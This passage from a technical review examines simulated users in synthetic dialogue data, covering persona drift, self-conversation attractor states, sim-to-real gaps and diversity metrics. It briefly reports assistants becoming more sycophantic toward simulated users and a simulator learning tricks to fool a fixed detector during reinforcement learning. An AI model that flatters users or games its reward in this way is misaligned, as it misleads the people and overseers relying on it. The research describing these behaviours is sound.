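Relabelling reduced drift in all three models tested, by 0.006 to 0.042. The largest reduction was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, while DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable change. The reductions are small, and the measure can't fully separate a change of character from a change of wording. The sample contained three conversations for each of 50 personas, but the three were probably close to repeats because the temperature was zero, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of conversations suggests.

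### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Even agents that keep their roles can drift into a habitual way of talking. Researchers call this an attractor state, a term from dynamical systems theory for a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's testing. Researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns. In 90–100% of interactions, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spirals) or blank messages.

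*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites this result as showing that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression to symbolic messages. In the system card, that figure covers only the early shift to philosophy, and the later stage occurred in "most" interactions.

Each copy may respond to its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth, an explanation Ko and Geiping attribute to the writer Scott Alexander. A human partner would usually get bored or change the subject, but a second copy of the same model has the same tendency as the first. When Anthropic's researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual material appeared. Giving the model a specific task or role also helps, but the same state still appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests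 that did so.

Newer models fall into other patterns. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the spiritual ending disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. But 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations with itself shrank to exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

Unlike most training data, these conversations had no purpose. Ko and Geiping gave theirs more structure by having seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. When both agents were copies of the same model, their messages started out similar to other models' messages and then became more typical of that model. In an LLM judge's style scores, Grok 4.1 agreed least with its copy. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.837 out of 1 for agreement and 0.028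 for rebuttal, even though its two copies had opposite sides to defend.

To show that the models end in different places, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score from the vectors of each model's final messages. A model's score is the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the closest other model, divided by the average squared distance of its own final messages from their centre. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and the researchers interpret any value above 1 as separation.

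That threshold is too low, because *D*(A, B) always equals *W*(A) + *W*(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres. The score is therefore

1 + (*W*(B) + squared distance between centres) / *W*(A),

which can't be less than 1. Two models whose final messages were scattered over exactly the same region would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below that. (The eighth score is for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran only in shorter conversations.) A score below 2 doesn't prove overlap either, since it also depends on how spread out the other model's messages are.

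Two controls provide better evidence. In one, some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and reached similar regions. In the other, both agents were neutral "discussants", and the conversations still separated by model. So the debating roles did not create the patterns, although this comparison relies on a two-dimensional plot of 384-dimensional data.

### One model in both roles, or two different models

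Ko and Geiping found that using a different model for each role only partly breaks these habits, because the models influence each other. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. Some of this would happen anyway, since two agents in the same debate are discussing the same points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed most.

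Mixing models doesn't prevent loops either. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 and gave them 50 opening sentences. Within 25 turns, 35 of the conversations had become repetitive. One began with train stations at night and ended in a list of sentences starting "I like to go to the local". The test was harsh because these were base models without chat training or instructions, and each saw only the other's last message, so a repeated message easily produced another repeat.

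*SPASM* offers the most detailed comparison. Luo and Laban generated ten conversations for each persona with all nine pairings of three models. They measured how far apart the simulated user's messages were across conversations with the same persona, and how often the conversation most similar to a given one came from the same persona. The last column of the table shows the rate of echoing that people counted in the separate test with ordinary transcripts.

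| Responder | Simulated user | Distance within a persona | Closest conversation has same persona | Echoing without relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 96% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.08 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-Plus | 0.09 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen-Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 | 82% | 57% |
| Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 92% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | Qwen-Plus | 0.16 | 98% | 19% |
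| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 50% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.18 | 92% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus | 0.18 | 93% | 33% |

In Luo and Laban's results, the choice of responder explains how tight the clusters are much better than whether both roles use the same model. Every pair with GPT-4o-mini as responder has a distance of 0.08 or 0.09, whichever model plays the user. Luo and Laban conclude that using the same model in both roles gives tighter clusters, citing a distance of about 0.09 for same-model pairs and 0.34 for one mixed pair. But only GPT-4o-mini paired with itself is at 0.09. The other same-model pairs are at 0.16 and 0.18, and the tightest pair of all is mixed. Echoing depends more on the simulated user, and GPT-4o-mini is the worst in that role with every partner.

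The pair at 0.34 is the most varied, but much of its extra spread looks like noise. A conversation's closest match comes from the same persona only half the time, so many of the simulated users no longer sound like the people they are supposed to be. Two other pairs with DeepSeek as responder are more promising because they have about twice the spread of the GPT-4o-mini pairs and still match the persona at least 92% of the time. As with M2M, though, we can't tell whether the variety is realistic without real conversations for comparison.

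### What the failures do to a training set

None of these researchers trained a model on the faulty conversations, but the way fine-tuning works suggests the likely effects. Fine-tuning normally trains a model only on the assistant's messages, so the effect depends on which agent leaves its role. If the assistant starts talking like a customer, the model would learn to do the same. If the simulated user starts talking like staff, the model would learn to answer users who behave that way. In the financial-planning example, the user later offers the responder support and the responder thanks it. An assistant trained on that exchange would learn to accept comfort from the person it should be helping.

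Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of conversations that ended successfully, such as with a completed booking. A filter that checks for task success would therefore have kept every case they counted.

Persona drift makes a dataset look more varied than it is. A developer may start with 500 personas, but if many of the simulated users start responding like the same agreeable adviser after a few messages, the assistant's training data will include few examples of blunt or anxious people. The harm is more direct if the developer also uses the data to train a better simulated user, because that model would learn to drift.

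Attractor states distort the training set by filling it with repetitive messages. If every assistant message counts equally, a conversation with five useful replies and ten rounds of thanks and farewells provides twice as many examples of politeness as of help. The model would also learn to continue conversations after the user's problem is solved, so any new conversations it generated would be harder to end.

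## How simulated users differ from real people

A simulated user can stay in its role throughout a conversation and still behave unlike any real user. The clearest way to check for this is to give people and simulators the same tasks with the same assistant and compare how they behave.

### The same customer-service tasks with people and simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to replace the simulated user in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants. The test has 165 tasks, such as returning an air purifier or booking a flight. Each participant read a description of a customer's goal and chatted with an assistant running GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same assistant.

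The researchers compared four dimensions of behaviour, using word lists and text patterns to count features of the users' messages:

- **Communication style:** length, politeness and variation between messages.
- **Information pattern:** how much the user reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?"
- **Error reaction:** frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

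A feature's score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), where *M* is its value for the simulator and *H* is its value for people. The score is 100 when the two are equal. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. Polite messages made up 49.0% of GPT-4o's and 15.3% of people's, which gives about 48.

The composite index averages the four dimensions with two further scores. One compares how often the assistant succeeds with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The other compares the ratings that simulators and people give the assistant. People compared with other people scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

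When asked for a name and postcode in the air purifier task, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, gave the same facts in two polite clauses and added that it did not remember the order number. The simulated user finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Because that is the highest of many results, it shows how much the choice of simulator can change the success rate, not how large the error typically is. Both figures rely on τ-bench's automatic check of the shop's or airline's database. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

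The participants were not real customers either. They followed written instructions, as the MultiWOZ workers did, and the researchers used an LLM judge to remove conversations in which people had played their part badly. This filtering probably removed some of the confusion and carelessness that real customers show, so the true gap between simulated users and real customers may be larger.

### Why cooperative users make training data too easy

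Suppose the simulated kettle customer's first message gives the order number, describes the cracked lid, mentions the Friday deadline and asks for a refund if the shop can't meet it. The assistant then needs only one look-up and one reply. A real customer might write "kettle broken", give the number of a different order and answer only one of the assistant's two questions.

An assistant fine-tuned on conversations in which simulated users supply every detail learns to act on complete information. It sees few examples of asking for a missing detail, noticing a wrong order number or continuing after an angry message. Filtering for success can make this worse, because easy conversations are the most likely to succeed.

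Conversations also fail for different reasons with simulated users than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failures of each kind, also on τ-bench, in *Lost in Simulation*. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. Users were the source of 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the failures with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend more time correcting the assistant's actions and less on helping it recover when a customer misunderstands. These points about training are inferences, since neither group of researchers trained an assistant on the conversations.

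### Which people the simulator stands in for

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and gave each four of 18 shopping tasks. GPT-4o served as the assistant and, for comparison, also as the simulated user. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated user turns and 19.9% of human ones. The simulator also asked questions about twice as often (18.8% of turns versus 9.8%). Its messages were about as long as people's, so length alone doesn't explain the extra politeness.

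In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, the researchers changed only the model that played the user. The assistant succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake that difference for an improvement in the assistant.

The assistant's success rate also varied between groups of people. In the United States, it succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The overall gap between the dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. However, they recruited only white speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of AAVE, so the study can't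 separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

A single simulated user gives one success rate for everyone, so it can't reveal these differences. It also predicted the assistant's success less accurately for some groups than for others. The gap between the assistant's success rate with people and with the simulator, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers.

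Part of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They defined difficulty by the simulator's results over five attempts, so the hardest group contained tasks it had failed every time. People succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at those tasks, but the simulator would probably also have succeeded at some of them in a new set of attempts. The comparison between dialects is more reliable because the researchers compared both groups of speakers with the same simulated results.

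### Conversations without an assigned task

A customer arranging a return has limited choice about what to say. Differences between simulated and real users should be easier to see when people can choose what to talk about. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such conversations with 530 people from 52 countries. Each person talked to four models about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and their own description of their values and how AI should behave.

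A language model graded the users' messages from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated twins |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agreement with and praise for the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

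The twins also chose different subjects, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israel–Palestine conflict, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Models with safety training tend not to raise the first three.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by converting the messages into vectors and calculating the distance between every pair of users. The twins were much closer together than the people, even though each twin had a different person's profile. They compared the two sets of distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The statistic was above 0.90 for every type of conversation, and the difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing.

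The assistants were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated when replying to simulated users than to real ones. When a real user became more agreeable, the assistant tended to become more agreeable in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the assistant tended to become less agreeable. An unrealistic user therefore also changes the assistant's replies, which are what an assistant learns from in fine-tuning.

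After the conversations, the twins did rank the four models in the same overall order as the participants. But a twin picked its own participant's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues call their method relatively naive, so these results do not show the limit of what simulators can do.

### Comparing the full range of behaviour

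Zhou and colleagues' index compares averages. If real customers are polite in 15% of messages overall, a simulator that makes every customer polite in 15% of messages gets a perfect score, even if some real customers are always polite and many never are. Measuring coverage requires comparing how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, made such a comparison with 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. A language model extracted the user's goal from each one. A simulator then pursued the same goal with a fixed assistant. The comparison had four steps:

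1. **Describe.** A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation: how they make requests, respond, give background and write, and which dialogue acts they perform.
2. **Embed.** A text-embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm divides the real and simulated vectors together into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
4. **Compare.** The share of real conversations in each group gives a distribution *P*, and the share of simulated ones gives a distribution *Q*.

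The first step is meant to remove topic and wording, so that two people who correct a mistake in the same way end up close together regardless of topic. To check the groups, the researchers showed people three descriptions, two from the same group. People picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

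forward KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)]

backward KL = Σ *Q*(*c*) log [*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)]

The sum runs over all groups *c*. Forward KL is large when real users often do something that the simulator rarely does. Backward KL is large when the simulator often does something that real users rarely do. Both are zero if the distributions match.

An invented case with three kinds of behaviour shows the difference:

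| Behaviour | Real share *P* | Simulated share *Q* | Forward term | Backward term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.235 | 0.376 |
| Vague request | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.137 | −0.087 |
| Blunt correction | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.599 | −0.030 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Most of the forward total comes from blunt corrections, which a fifth of real users make but the simulator almost never produces. A forward total well above the backward one indicates that the simulator is missing behaviour that real users show. Swapping the two columns of shares would swap the totals, and the simulator's main fault would then be adding behaviour that real users seldom show.

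The researchers also report the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric and, with natural logarithms, can't exceed about 0.69. As a baseline, they paired each real conversation with another real user's conversation about a similar goal.

| User | Coding: forward / backward KL | Coding: JS | Writing: forward / backward KL | Writing: JS |
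|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | .025 / .025 | .028 | .016 / .017 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .260 / .256 | .246 | .482 / .471 | .466 |
| GPT-5.4 | .261 / .265 | .248 | .482 / .489 | .479 |
| HumanLM | .268 / .257 | .247 | .514 / .519 | .531 |
| UserLM | .328 / .388 | .349 | .392 / .424 | .411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .584 / .591 | .608 | .630 / .642 | .660 |

None of the 24 simulators came close to the real-to-real baseline. The best JS score was about nine times the baseline for coding and twenty times for writing. Larger models did better in some model families but not in others.

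The published divergence values can't all describe the same pair of distributions. JS divergence is at most a quarter of the sum of the forward and backward values. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, that limit is 0.129, but the table lists a JS divergence of 0.246. The nearly equal forward and backward values would otherwise suggest that simulators miss and add behaviour in similar amounts.

The likely cause is smoothing, a small addition to each group that prevents division by zero. Mehri and colleagues set it to 1/500 for the KL measures. If they added this to each group's share rather than its count, the additions sum to 1, and half of each smoothed distribution is spread evenly over all 500 groups. This would turn the 0.50 and 0.26 in the invented case into 0.050 and 0.049, almost completely hiding the missing behaviour. The JS values don't appear to have this problem, so they are a better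 guide to the size of the gap.

The two groups also talked to different assistants, the WildChat users to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the simulators to the newer Qwen3.5. People may need to correct a weaker assistant more often, so some of the measured gap may be due to the assistant rather than the simulated user. The real-to-real baseline doesn't account for this, because both sides of it come from WildChat.

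The descriptions show that simulators miss some behaviours of real users and add others. When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions, as real users do. It did not reproduce their terse, businesslike and commanding messages, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks.

Using several simulators can help if they have different faults. When the program chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, JS fell to 0.226, which closed about a tenth of the gap between Gemini alone and real users. For writing, pairing Gemini with UserLM gave a JS of 0.401, compared with 0.411 for the better of the two alone, but for coding the pair did slightly worse than Gemini alone. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave alike, gave worse results than Gemma alone.

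### Simulators trained on human conversations

UserLM and HumanLM are small models trained specifically to play users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes UserLM's training as "flipping the dialogue". UserLM learned to write the user's messages in WildChat instead of the assistant's, given the conversation so far and a summary of what the user wanted.

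HumanLM describes the user's state, such as a goal, opinion or emotion, as well as writing the message. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching what the real person's response showed. The only version available for testing was trained on opinions.

Both models do well in Mehri and colleagues' comparison and badly on Zhou and colleagues' index:

| Simulator | Mehri: coding, rank of 24 | Mehri: writing, rank of 24 | Zhou: index | Zhou: rank of 31 |
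|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | 7 | 1 | 62.0 | joint 23 |
| HumanLM | 2 | 5 | 46.9 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 61.7 | 27 |

The tasks explain part of the conflict. A τ-bench customer has to give exact details and stick to conditions, which small specialised models lose track of. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to realism. Mehri and colleagues gave each simulator a goal but did not score whether the simulator pursued it. Gul and colleagues did score this and found that UserLM conveyed 64.2% of the points in its goal and HumanLM 58.2%, compared with 96.0% for the real users.

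Gemini 3.1 Pro follows instructions well, so its place near the bottom of Zhou and colleagues' index needs a different explanation. The index counts surface features, including short messages, identification numbers and dashes. Mehri and colleagues' descriptions leave out most of these, so a simulator can make the same moves as a person even if its wording is unlike anything a person would write.

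UserLM also had an advantage in Mehri and colleagues' test because its training data overlapped with the WildChat conversations used there, so they advise caution about its score. They raise no such concern about HumanLM, but its strong result on coding is still puzzling. When Gul and colleagues tested HumanLM on other WildChat goals, only 1.4% of its conversations got past even one of three programs trained to recognise machine-written text.

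Gul and colleagues tried to combine UserLM's style with a better memory for the task. They fine-tuned a model on real users' messages, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for conveying the whole goal, ending at the right time and fooling a detector. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator learned a few tricks instead of natural writing when the detector was fixed. The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced conversations that were both complete and natural in 46.2% of attempts. The rate was 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for the prompted GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations.

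Gul and colleagues say that reinforcement learning did not reduce naturalness, but two of their three detectors rated UserLM-2.0's conversations less likely to be human after it. A conversation passed their test if at least one detector classified it as human. A detector trained specifically on each simulator's output gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. A general detector's scores also fell, while a commercial detector's scores rose.

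Training on logs from the intended setting can work much better. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 8,040 real conversations between customers and merchants on a mobile app. It rewarded its simulator for matching both the outcome and the way a real customer's interest rose or fell. In the test conversations, 51.24% of real customers left their contact details, compared with 50.5% of simulated ones. Six general-purpose models given only a prompt ranged from 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, so prompted simulators are not always too compliant. HumanLM, retrained on the same logs, reached 13.2%.

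When Chen and colleagues showed people a real and a simulated conversation, participants identified the real one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But the simulation method needs thousands of logged conversations.

### What prompting can change

A developer without logs can at least ask the simulator to behave less like an assistant. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the standard prompt on 50 tasks:

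| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with politeness markers | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

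The new prompt reduced excess politeness, made the simulator reveal less at the start, and brought clarifying questions close to the human rate. But it also produced too much doubt and, despite the instruction about frustration, less emotion. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of these faults are easy to fix in other ways. For example, a program can delete the dashes, though adding frustration at the right moment is harder.

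Seshadri and colleagues found similarly mixed effects. Limiting the simulator's politeness made it better at predicting the assistant's success with African American Vernacular English speakers but worse for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulator a name and city from the participant's country improved predictions for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria and worsened them for Kenya. Each condition used only 18 tasks, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

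Asking a model directly for difficult behaviour can produce too much of it. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) had models continue real meetings and debates. These contain many interruptions, evasive answers and misunderstandings, although they are not conversations with an assistant. An LLM judge rated the human speakers 5.7 out of 10 for collaboration. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, scored 8.6 with an ordinary prompt. When the researchers listed ten kinds of difficult behaviour and asked for them at the human rate, the model's score fell to 1.3.

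The same instructions had almost no effect when GPT-4.1 wrote 30 turns in one pass, and the score stayed at 9.4. A developer who generates whole conversations at once may therefore ask for difficult customers and still get cooperative ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human conversations brought the one-turn score to 5.7, the human average, but the simulated speakers reached it differently, by repeating themselves and agreeing with what someone had just said.

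## Why generated conversations resemble one another

Generated conversations can lack variety after a single round of generation, before anyone trains a model on them. For example, most of the simulated kettle customers might open politely, give the order number, receive an apology and accept a refund. How severe the problem looks depends a good deal on the measure of diversity.

### Counting words and patterns

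The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, then adds the four ratios. The highest possible score is 4.

As with the word pairs in M2M and DSTC2, the score falls as the amount of text grows. In a sample of 500 news stories, the full articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.64, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and scored 3.04. Summaries by StableLM, a language model, averaged 133 words and scored 2.67, so they look slightly more varied than the articles and much less varied than the openings. Similarly, a set of conversations with talkative customers will tend to score lower than a set with terse ones, even if it covers more kinds of complaint. Cutting every text to the same length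 makes the comparison fairer but discards the rest of each text.

Self-BLEU compares texts in pairs, treating one as a reference and measuring how many short word sequences the other shares with it, so it mainly catches copied phrases. Its scores depended little on length in the news test, but four of the six models scored 0.002 or less, about the same as the human writers.

Both measures can miss repeated grammatical patterns. "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid" and "My toaster came with a faulty lever" share few words but have the same structure. To find such patterns, the researchers replaced each word with its part of speech and compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more. Of all the measures they tried, this one revealed the most differences between human and model summaries.

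Arguments can repeat too, even when the grammar varies. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates, then had five language models answer the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The models also moved from supporting a claim to making a proposal more than twice as often as people did. A count of n-grams would have missed most of this repetition. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between models and people, because the researchers kept one representative argument per model, which leaves out unusual answers, and because the newspaper had invited its writers, presumably to disagree.

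### Measuring distance in meaning

Text embeddings make it possible to compare meanings instead of words. The usual measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts, using the same distance as for persona drift earlier.

Texts that answer the same request are always fairly similar, so an average similarity of 0.8 (a distance of 0.2) does not necessarily mean they are near-duplicates. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. An average also doesn't show how similarity varies within a set. A set with one dominant idea and a few odd exceptions can have the same average as a set of mild rewordings.

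Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). They controlled the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items fell into them (balance) and how much the categories differed (disparity). Average distance did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph entropy, which first links the items into a network, did best overall. The texts came from Wikipedia, so the ranking might differ for conversations.

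### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turned similarity into a count of effectively different items. For *n* dialogues, the user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical dialogues and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between all pairs form an *n* × *n* matrix *K*. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

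exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where 0 log 0 counts as 0.

If four dialogues are completely different, *K*/4 has ¼ along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it has four eigenvalues of ¼. The sum is log 4, and the score is 4. If the dialogues form two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs are completely different from each other, *K*/4 has two 2×2 blocks filled with ¼ and zeros everywhere else. Each block has eigenvalues ½ and 0, so the sum is log 2 and the score is 2.

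| Four dialogues | Eigenvalues of *K*/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All completely different | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Three copies and one different | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Four copies | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Similarity of 0.7 between every pair | 0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 2.18 |

If all kinds of dialogue are equally common and completely different from one another, doubling the number of kinds doubles the score. Average distance barely changes once there are many kinds. Going from 50 to 100 kinds raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

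The last row of the table shows a weakness of the Vendi score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies expressing different ideas can have a similarity of about 0.7, and four such replies would score only 2.18. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same similarity function on similar material.

The Vendi score also needs no real conversations for comparison, which is useful for a developer without users. But random nonsense would score well, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

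Coverage does require real conversations, as does the forward divergence used earlier for simulated users.

A set of generated texts can be highly diverse and still miss much of what people say. When Kim and colleagues asked Gemini for a set of essays that varied as widely as possible, 82% of its main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. Yet the essays covered only 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made. Many of Gemini's other arguments were ones that nobody in the debate had raised.

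### Cautious sampling and too few seeds

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt produces nearly the same conversation every time. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times, feeding each version back in. With greedy decoding, most chains soon began to repeat. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences, and longer starting sentences usually did too.

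More randomness doesn't solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on WildChat messages and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. These were single replies, not conversations. At a temperature of 1.0, the average similarity among a model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The researchers then raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which excludes words far less probable than the most likely one. They report that 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

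Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed some of these answers and found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Some excess similarity remains, but less than the original figures suggest. The comparison may not be exact, because most of Jiang and colleagues' percentages describe averages for each request rather than individual pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other sampling methods.

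Changing the request makes a much larger difference. Answers to different requests had a median similarity of only about 0.11. If a developer generates 10,000 conversations from 100 seeds, each seed has to produce 100, and those will tend to resemble one another. More seeds should help, though less than the 0.11 suggests, because WildChat requests range from mottos to invented religions, while every conversation in a shop's training set is about an order.

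Yun, An and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Price of Format* that the usual ways of formatting prompts may also reduce variety.

### Preference training and typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training causes narrowing because people favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias, and they model the reward for a reply *y* as

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*),

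where *r*_true is the reply's real usefulness and *p*(*y*) is its probability under the base model, before chat training. A positive α means that raters give extra credit to typical replies.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of the difference in helpfulness ratings may be deserved, because a typical reply may also be clearer, and matching replies on correctness doesn't control for clarity.

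The effect on variety follows from how reinforcement learning from human feedback works. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Substituting the reward above gives a new probability proportional to

*p*(*y*)^γ × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

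Suppose a kettle customer has three equally useful replies: accept the refund, ask for a discount or demand a manager. The base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 2, training squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The demand for a manager almost disappears, although it is as useful as the other replies. The actual value of γ is unknown because the HelpSteer test used probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

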